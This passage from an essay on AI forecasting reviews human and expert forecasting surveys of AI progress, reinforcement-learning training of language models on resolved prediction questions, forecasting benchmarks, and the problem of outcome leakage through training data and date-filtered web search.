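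Steinhardt also offers a small piece of evidence that calibration practice helps. His median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, close to the AI experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed his. Steinhardt thinks his range was wider mainly because he had practised calibration more. This is his own account of a single forecast, and he knew more about AI than most people who practise calibration.

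His MATH forecast was also partly a Fermi estimate. He listed possible sources of improvement and how much each might add, and said that a gain of 14 percentage points was easy to imagine. The score rose by 18 points, to 69.6%. When he reviewed his list, he realized he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, a mistake he could correct in his next forecast. If he had only extended a trend line, he would have learned just that his forecast was too low.

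*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites Steinhardt's work as showing that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt's evidence doesn't establish that the researchers learned from feedback, as the review's wording suggests. His low opinion of experts in the first year came from informal hallway conversations, while in the second year he was judging formal forecasts with a small reward for accuracy. He thinks part of the difference comes from the extra effort and from which experts chose to take part.

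Hypermind's poor result has other possible explanations. A participant commented that the site limited how wide a forecast could be, and that it displayed the current score, which could pull uninformed forecasters towards it. Another reader wondered whether some were old forecasts that nobody had updated.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a review also published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, found no overall bias towards forecasting AI progress that was too slow or too fast. It also found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead. But when the crowd was too optimistic, it was often far off. The true value fell below the 10th percentile of the forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below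 the 10th.

### A year of forecasts by AI enthusiasts

A survey on AI progress in 2025 tested people who knew much more about AI. AI Digest, a website on the subject, ran it and recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and the social network X. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group included well-known forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th.

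Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests programming, Cybench tests hacking, OSWorld tests computer use, and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics. The table shows the median forecasts for the end of 2025. Respondents could also give 80% ranges, and the last column shows how many of these ranges contained the outcome. OpenAI announced its o3 model after the survey opened, so three of the starting values changed while people were answering, though RE-Bench's barely moved.

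| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
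| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The respondents were well calibrated by the standards of the quiz-question studies. Across all seven questions, about 77% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome, whereas the petroleum engineering students' ranges contained 2.6 out of ten values before their lectures. But fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have had more practice. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. And because the 900 ranges cover only seven outcomes, they provide only seven tests of whether the group as a whole overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress.

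A median forecast can be accurate because errors cancel out. On FrontierMath, the median of the forecasts made before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. The combined median was 40%, almost exactly right. The RE-Bench forecast looks equally good, but its outcome comes from a test of one model on five of the seven problems. Some respondents also forecast average scores above 1.82, the highest possible. They could have found that limit by averaging the maximum scores listed with the question.

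The written explanations for the Cybench forecasts suggest to Epoch AI that some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from "low" to "medium", 65% that the rating for models' ability to act on their own would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from "medium" to "high". All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no result. The average Brier score for the three forecasts, on the 0 to 1 version, is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Respondents went wrong mainly on weapons, where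 many doubted that a model could devise a truly new threat, but the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with basic training.

The biggest surprise was revenue, which came out at nearly twice the median forecast. The survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, based on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting value, while actual revenue grew to about 4.8 times the true starting value over the year. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated starting value and the underestimated growth each account for about half of the error. Epoch AI attributes more of it to growth, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue only to double or triple.

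Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the AI benchmark results about as well as those who expected such machines later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. This is reassuring, because enthusiasts can look skilful in a year when AI happens to advance quickly. It also means that a year of benchmark results is little help in judging whose long-range view is right.

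### The 2026 panel results

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median forecast therefore summarises the views of people who disagree a great deal.

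In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score that AI systems would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

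A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about one time in 20. The chance of a lucky result was higher than that because the question counts the best score by any model. The experts still missed the outcome, but a single test with 15 problems can't show that they were four years too slow.

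By spring 2026, superforecasters were no longer always more cautious than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, in which panelists forecast when an AI system would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, superforecasters also expected it slightly sooner, with a median of 2047 against the experts' 2050. To qualify, a system has to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

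Superforecasters also changed their minds more than experts did. In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between the two groups by about half.

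Both groups may still have underestimated the pace of AI progress. They also forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with nearly eight months to go, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

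### When the trend itself changes

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. METR had measured roughly that rate for 2019 to 2025, using tasks that systems complete half the time. A forecaster who extended that trend would have arrived at almost the same number as the panelists, though they may have reached their forecasts in other ways. But the trend had sped up, and the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the recent doubling time for the 80% measure at 4.2 months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would become about six hours by the end of the year.

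This problem affects practice on past AI questions as well as on politics. Suppose a pastcaster answers a hundred questions from years when task lengths doubled every seven months, and learns that rate well. If task lengths now double every 4.2 months, his forecasts will be too low by a factor of 2.2 after one year and five after two. Although his feedback was accurate, more practice on the same years would only make him more confident in the old rate.

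A player who practises on a sudden jump could make the opposite mistake and expect too much progress. The FrontierMath forecasters saw o3 raise the score from 2% to 24% within weeks, then forecast slightly too high. A pastcasting host can reduce both problems by choosing vantage dates from slow and fast periods and including questions where a trend broke. The player then learns how often trends change, which is more useful than learning a single rate of progress.

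### Wrong habits or missing facts?

Superforecasters' errors on AI questions have two plausible explanations, which lead to opposite advice about practice. The first is that practice has given them a habit of expecting too little change in AI. On most questions about world politics, a forecaster does well by assuming that little will change before the deadline, and after hundreds of such questions she may carry that assumption over to AI. If so, more practice on ordinary past questions could make her AI forecasts worse. She should also still expect too little change in AI after she learns the latest results, and her caution should help her in fields where change is slow.

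The other reading is that superforecasters in 2022 reasoned well but didn't know how fast language models were improving or why. In that case, their forecasts should catch up with the experts' once they learn this, and people who follow AI closely should do well even without much general forecasting practice. Fermi games and pastcasting on AI questions could then teach forecasters the facts they lacked.

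The climate results support the first reading, because the same caution helped in another field. The superforecasters' reaction to Minerva supports the second, since one piece of news greatly changed their forecasts. The good benchmark forecasts in the 2025 survey also support the second, though they covered only one year, while the tournament's questions covered two or more.

Neither reading explains all the results. AI experts on the panel badly underestimated the LiveCodeBench Pro score, so knowing the field isn't enough to forecast it well. And if practice on slow-moving questions had given superforecasters a fixed habit of expecting little change, they shouldn't now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts do. The first reading could still hold if superforecasters have learned a new base rate from their own mistakes. One tournament participant did so in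 2022, citing the 50.3% score on MATH against a forecast of 12.7% as a warning not to underestimate future progress. But the MATH score is also a fact about AI, so the second reading predicts the same change.

Some errors come from a mistaken idea of what the technology can do. De Neufville, a practised forecaster, now works with a company that builds language-model forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that a year earlier he thought such systems might be the wrong tool because they didn't seem able to produce new insights near the limits of human knowledge. Their success on open problems in mathematics changed his mind. A forecaster who knew every benchmark trend could have shared that doubt, and practising on old political questions wouldn't have corrected it.

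None of these results can show whether missing facts or habit was the problem, because nobody randomly assigned the forecasters to their groups. Superforecasters differ from AI experts in both knowledge and practice, and respondents to the 2025 survey had chosen to follow AI news. To test the two explanations, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of superforecasters a short briefing on current AI trends before they forecast. The briefed half should nearly match informed AI experts if missing facts were the problem, but most of the gap should remain if the problem was habit. Researchers could also randomly assign forecasters to practise pastcasting on either politics or AI, which would show whether the choice of old questions matters.

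*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would suit such an experiment. The organisers would need to ask about revenue, public opinion, law and energy as well as benchmarks, and to repeat the tournament over several years. Otherwise a burst of progress or a slow year could again decide which group looks best.

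## Language models trained and tested on past questions

Nobody has randomly assigned people to months of pastcasting, but researchers can run a similar experiment on language models. They train one copy of a model on resolved questions, leave another unchanged, and compare their forecasts of later events. Because the copies were identical before the training, a difference in their accuracy is easier to attribute to the training than a difference between groups of volunteers would be. A language model can also answer thousands of questions in a few days, and the training can reward each forecast according to its score.

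### One round of training

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025. The questions came from *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of resolved events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as a crowd forecast. All 1,028 training events came after the model's release, so it could not have read how they ended. The model forecast most events from several different dates, which made 3,965 tasks.

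In each task, the model receives a question and a vantage date. It searches an archive of news articles published by that date, reads the ones it selects, and can run short calculations. It then gives a probability for every possible outcome, and a program calculates the Brier score from what happened. The program runs the same task several times, and the attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The program then adjusts the model so that attempts that scored better than average become more likely and the others less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

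Suppose four attempts at a yes-or-no question give 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the true probability is 65%. The table shows how far each attempt's Brier score (0 to 1 version) is from the group's average, with positive numbers for scores better than the average.

| Forecast | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average over both | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | 0.185 | −0.01 | −0.50 |
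| 60% | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 70% | 0.045 | −0.055 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.095 | −0.205 | −0.01 | 0.29 |

Over many such questions, the forecasts of 60% and 70% earn a reward and the other two a penalty, so the model drifts towards 65%. A common version of the method also divides each difference by the spread (standard deviation) of the group's scores. In this example, the scores vary almost twice as much when the event doesn't happen, so the division gives those cases too little weight and 80% becomes the best-rewarded forecast.

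Ye, Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of exaggeration in practice. Dividing by the spread worsened the model's Brier and log scores but hardly changed how often the outcome it rated most likely occurred. Like a prize for first place, the division rewarded exaggeration even though the underlying score rewards honesty.

Without that step, training improved the model's forecasts. On 230 events from March to May 2026, after the training period, its Brier score on the 0 to 2 version fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771. The outcome the model rated most likely happened 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Its average on a relative log score like Sage's rose from −0.73 to −0.40, so it still scored much worse than Polymarket's prices.

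The model could have improved by finding better evidence or by judging it better. To measure each effect separately, the researchers saved the articles that the trained and untrained versions had found, then had several models forecast from one set or the other with no further research. Using the trained version's articles improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Better judgment mattered more, as the trained version beat the untrained version by about 0.06 when both had the same articles.

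Without any articles, the untrained version scored 0.801, worse than giving every option the same probability, while the trained version scored 0.765. So the model learned, among other things, to stop making confident guesses without evidence, much as people in the human feedback studies mainly became less confident. But it also learned more than caution, because the trained version gained more from reading articles than the untrained one did.

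Training on several vantage dates per event also helped. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668 instead of 0.626, and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. The single-date version may have done worse partly because it had fewer distinct tasks to learn from.

### What different rewards teach

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had already used the Brier score as a reward for a much smaller model. When the model failed to give a readable probability, one rule gave it the worst possible score of 1, and another gave it 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that a model of this size, trained with rewards of this kind, matched larger models' reported accuracy and was better calibrated. It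 adds that this suggests, but doesn't establish, that a good reward can partly make up for a smaller model.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) needed far more questions than forecasting platforms could supply, so for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* they had language models write questions from about 248,000 news articles. The questions are open-ended. One asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the model must give a name, without a list of options, and its confidence in that name.

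More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer, despite explicit instructions to avoid this. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After the researchers removed the leaks, training improved the model. When they applied all their filters, the model did even better, although it was trained on only a third of the questions. The final training set had 52,183 questions, about 7% of those first written.

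The reward also needed correcting. With a Brier-style reward, a model that gives its best guess with an honest confidence of p scores p² on average, while a model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence scores zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores only 0.01 on average. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers then added one point for every correct answer, which raised the average score for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Stating an honest confidence still maximizes the average reward, because the extra point doesn't depend on the confidence given.

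The finished model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, after its training period, it got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. Its calibration also improved on factual and scientific quiz questions unrelated to forecasting. This is evidence that calibration can transfer from forecasting to trivia, whereas people who practise on trivia hope for transfer to forecasting.

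A model that learns to judge evidence it is given may not get better at finding evidence. Chandak and colleagues supplied the articles their model used during training. Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air the same way, then had it do its own research. It used its tools about eight times per forecast, compared with 12 before training. Its Brier score was 0.765, compared with 0.731 before training, though that difference could be due to chance. The trained model did improve on a second set of questions.

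The choice of proper scoring rule affects how a trained model performs. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares copies of one model trained with five different proper scoring rules. Most of the copies beat the untrained model. The copy trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and discrimination, and the copy trained with the log score had the best log score and calibration.

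Models can also learn by imitation. Ye, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model to copy a larger model's research and forecasts, which reduced its Brier score on later events from 0.924 to 0.749, again using the 0 to 2 version of the score. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.771, so most of the improvement only brought the model up to that level. On yes-or-no questions, the trained model scored 0.539, still worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time.

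### The test environments of 2026

Researchers have built several environments in which language models can forecast past events. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bench to the Future 2, where models do their research in a frozen collection of web pages. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays three months of news in date order, so that a model can revise its forecasts daily and see outcomes as questions resolve. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, where models can search both an archive and the live web.

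| Environment | Test questions | Period | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future 2 | 1,417, yes-or-no | October to December 2025 | About 15 million saved web pages | Best single model has a Brier score of 0.131 (0 to 1) |
| FutureSim | 330, open-ended | January to March 2026 | 7.4 million news articles, the latest released day by day | Best model is right on 25% |
| Forecast-Dojo | 230 events, mostly with several options | March to May 2026 | 18.8 million news articles | Best model scores 0.546, Polymarket 0.498 (0 to 2) |
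| FABench | 287, yes-or-no | From July 2026 | 20 million saved news pages and screened web search | Leading models about level with Polymarket on 54 questions |

About 29% of the questions in Bench to the Future 2 resolved "yes", so a forecaster who gave 29% every time would score about 0.21. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, did much better. Liptay and colleagues claim that the benchmark can detect differences of 0.004, but this seems to be a best case. Opus beat the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.021), so a lead of 0.004 between them would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

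Because the evidence is frozen, the researchers could test the models' research and judgment separately. Opus led when each model did its own research. When all the models received the same research summaries, Gemini did better than Opus, scoring 0.141 to Opus's 0.153. Opus's lead therefore seems to come from finding better evidence, while Gemini is better at judging the evidence it is given.

Liptay and colleagues work for FutureSearch, which also built a more accurate forecaster that scored 0.119. They compared its explanations with those of ordinary models, using the ten principles of the Good Judgment Project's training. Thinking about how the forecast might be wrong was prominent in 38% of the better forecaster's explanations and in 10% of Opus's. Post-mortems were associated with the worst scores in the human tournament, but post-mortems mostly followed failed forecasts. The new comparison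 is also weakened by the fixed structure FutureSearch gave its forecaster's explanations, which the other models' explanations lacked.

Human experts then examined 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. In one, Opus gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would hold a long national strike, partly because their union's president had said there would be "no going back". He had also said the union would meet again before deciding. FutureSearch's forecaster gave 30%, and no such strike happened.

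Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had used language models to produce the questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. An expert who checked 100 of them found two with the wrong recorded outcome and two more that should have been cancelled. Bosse and colleagues also split some of the questions into subquestions, which improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. This is rare direct evidence that decomposition can help with forecasts of events. But the subquestions also led to extra research, so the gain may partly come from the added effort, as in Armstrong's experiment with tobacco production.

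FutureSim is harder because models have to think of the possible answers themselves. Its skill score is 1 for certainty about a correct answer, 0 for no forecast and −1 for certainty about a wrong answer. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored below zero when run with their standard software. Revealing outcomes along the way didn't always help. Some models treated the lessons in their own notes as established facts and then made overconfident mistakes. A person who draws a firm rule from one surprising outcome can make the same mistake.

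### Do models match the crowd?

Forecast-Dojo and FABench report different results. In Forecast-Dojo, all 12 models were less accurate than Polymarket's prices, and the gap widened over time. Between the first and last third of an event, the average score of models with research tools improved from 0.670 to 0.606 (lower is better), while the market's improved from 0.597 to 0.438. The models therefore gained less from new information than the traders did, though the traders could also use sources outside the news archive.

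In FABench, six of the eight models finished close to the market. The best was ahead by 2.7 points on the benchmark's 100-point index, or about 0.02 in Brier score. That lead could easily be luck, because with only 54 questions, the margin of error for comparing two forecasters is around 0.05 if forecasts vary about as much as in Bench to the Future 2. FABench also tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the models may really have improved.

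Search improved every model's Brier score across all 287 questions, but on about a quarter of them the average model still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. In one such case, every published forecast had overestimated a film's opening, and the models that searched found only those forecasts.

### Models that remember the outcome

These scores measure forecasting ability only if the model's training data didn't include the outcomes. People can skip questions whose outcomes they remember, but a model's answer may not show that the outcome was in its training data.

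Telling the model to ignore information from after a given date doesn't solve this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from before and after their training data ended, and told them to use only information from before 1 January 2023. Without that instruction, the models did far better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics, where it closed 33%, perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections and wars. Fischhoff's students likewise failed when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

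Reading a model's explanation doesn't reveal the problem either. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning made no reference to later events in almost 99% of their explanations, but their remaining gap on the Brier score was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have read about.

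More recent information could also explain a difference in scores before and after a cutoff. Training data that run to December include more about the situation in November than data that stop in September, even if neither includes the outcome. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that comparing scores before and after a cutoff can't by itself separate leakage from the effect of this information or from skill. They add information from outside the test, such as a set of matching questions known to be free of leaks. At the cutoffs they tested, five models whose raw scores had suggested leakage showed no significant sign of it.

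The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and Stadie want to know whether a model has read the answer, but someone pastcasting from January 2023 cannot use any news from November 2024, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

### Search results from after the vantage date

Even a model that did not learn a question's outcome in training can find it while searching the web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* audited date-filtered searches and found that they returned at least one page with a major leak of later information for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

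The researchers then had a model use different sets of pages to forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. It scored 0.11 with pages that strongly leaked the answer and 0.24 with clean pages, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Leaks in search results can therefore make a model with almost no forecasting skill appear very accurate.

Some leaks are hard to spot. For a question about North Korean missile tests, the filter returned a database first published in 2017 but updated until 2023. Another page was an old article, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about war between the United States and Iran, a timeline running to 2025 revealed the answer because it included no war. Leaks are more common for older questions, since their pages have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages returned for questions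 from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27% for 2025.

### What the remedies cost

Most of the remedies either limit what a model can read or make the questions expire.

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore later events | About half the unfair advantage remains |
| Use only questions from after the model's training data end | The questions expire as newer models appear |
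| Save web pages while the question is open | Researchers must plan ahead, and the model can read only what they saved |
| Use a dated news archive | It lacks many websites, and a page with a wrong date can still leak |
| Screen live web pages before the model sees them | Some legitimate pages get lost, and every page needs checking |
| Check each claim in the model's answer | Extra computing, and lower scores where the model relied on later facts |
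| Ask only about events that haven't happened | Researchers have to wait for the outcome |

Questions can quickly become too old to test new models. The questions in Bench to the Future 2 date from October 2025, and Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, which has training data up to January 2026, seemed to use knowledge from after October. Anyone comparing several models needs questions that are newer than the training data of all of them.

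Using saved pages doesn't remove every leak either. Wang and colleagues point out that Bench to the Future 2 ranks its saved pages with a live Google search, so the ranking can reveal information about the outcome. FABench ranks its archive using only information from before the vantage date.

FABench screens live web pages with a language model that checks when each page's text became public but never sees the question or the answer. This reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers repeated the check more carefully on 3,087 pages, they found only 14 that the reviewer had passed but that seemed to contain later information. Using the archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from research, so leaks from the live web can't explain most of it. Another weakness is that people or programs that could see the outcomes wrote some of FABench's questions.

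*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four defences against leaks: a search engine's date filter, a language model that checks each result for leaks, date limits on data tools, and a ban on the websites used to settle the questions. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), researchers instead check the individual claims in a model's answer and make the model write a new answer if any claim depends on later information. Accuracy fell most on tasks that relied heavily on such information, so the size of the fall shows roughly how much of the original score came from it.

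### Past questions against live ones

Live tests avoid leakage by asking models about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called ForecastBench, and Metaculus holds live tournaments for language-model forecasters. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters on ForecastBench and 0.101 for the best language model. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may have closed.

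The questions on ForecastBench and Bench to the Future 2 differ in difficulty, so the scores of 0.101 and 0.131 don't show that models do better on live questions. The questions behind Bench to the Future 2 allow a fairer comparison, because Bosse and colleagues researched them on the live web in October 2025, before most of the outcomes were known. GPT-5 scored 0.149 using that research. The newer GPT-5.4 later scored 0.151 on almost the same questions by pastcasting from saved pages. If the saved pages had leaked many answers, GPT-5.4 should have done clearly better. This is only mild evidence against leakage, though, because the two models did their research differently.

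*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on live questions, rewarding its forecasts after the questions resolve. The researchers saved a version of the model after each of eight consecutive days of training and tested all eight on the same 500 questions. Getting rewards this quickly requires questions that resolve within days, which excludes most of the questions that matter in AI forecasting.

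### Fermi questions for language models

Language models, like people, give ranges that are too narrow when they answer Fermi questions. *LLMs are Overconfident* introduced a benchmark called FermiEval and asked several models for ranges with a 99% chance of containing the answer. On average, only about 65% of the ranges contained it.

If a model's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its ranges would have to be about 2.8 times as wide on that scale to contain 99% of the answers. For example, a range from a third of the estimate to three times it would have to run from about a twentieth of the estimate to about 20 times it.

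The researchers corrected this with conformal prediction. They used questions with known answers to measure how far the true values fell outside a model's ranges, then widened its later ranges enough to cover the chosen share of true values. This raised coverage to 99% and improved a score that penalises both misses and excessive width. But the correction is applied after the model answers, so it doesn't train the model. It also depends on the new questions being about as hard as the ones used to set it. A Fermi player could do the same by checking how often her past ranges contained the true answer and widening her next ones to match.

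None of these studies trained a model on Fermi questions and then tested its forecasts, so they don't show whether practice at estimation improves forecasting, even for language models.

### What people can copy

Pastcasters can easily borrow some of these methods. They can forecast the same event from several successive dates and see the outcome only at the end. They can do their own research instead of always using articles supplied by a host, since the model trained on supplied articles later did less research. However, doing their own research makes them more likely to find the answer. They can also make a low-confidence guess on a hard question instead of skipping it.

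Four friends can imitate this comparison between attempts by forecasting the same question separately, then looking at how the better scorers reasoned. As in training, one result is mostly luck, so they would have to look for habits that went with good scores over many questions.

People can't practice on as many questions as a model can. At ten minutes each, the 3,965 tasks in Ye, Zhang and colleagues' training set would take a person 660 hours, and the 52,183 questions written from news articles would take more than four years of full-time work. The amount of practice may matter, because Chandak and colleagues found that a model's scores kept improving as they added questions. In the calibration studies, by contrast, people gained almost nothing after their first round of feedback.

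A person can also attempt each question fairly only once, because they remember the answer afterwards. A model can attempt it many times, since its training data ends at a fixed date and it doesn't carry the outcome from one attempt to the next. This advantage is greatest on questions about AI, where keen players remember many of the outcomes.

Researchers have so far made little use of that advantage. Their question sets consist mostly of politics, economics and other current affairs, and many of the questions resolved within weeks or a few months. Chandak and colleagues found that training made a model's probabilities for events up to 2028 more consistent with one another, but consistent forecasts can all be wrong. Researchers could train one copy of a model on questions about politics and another on questions about AI, then compare the two, within weeks and without recruiting volunteers.
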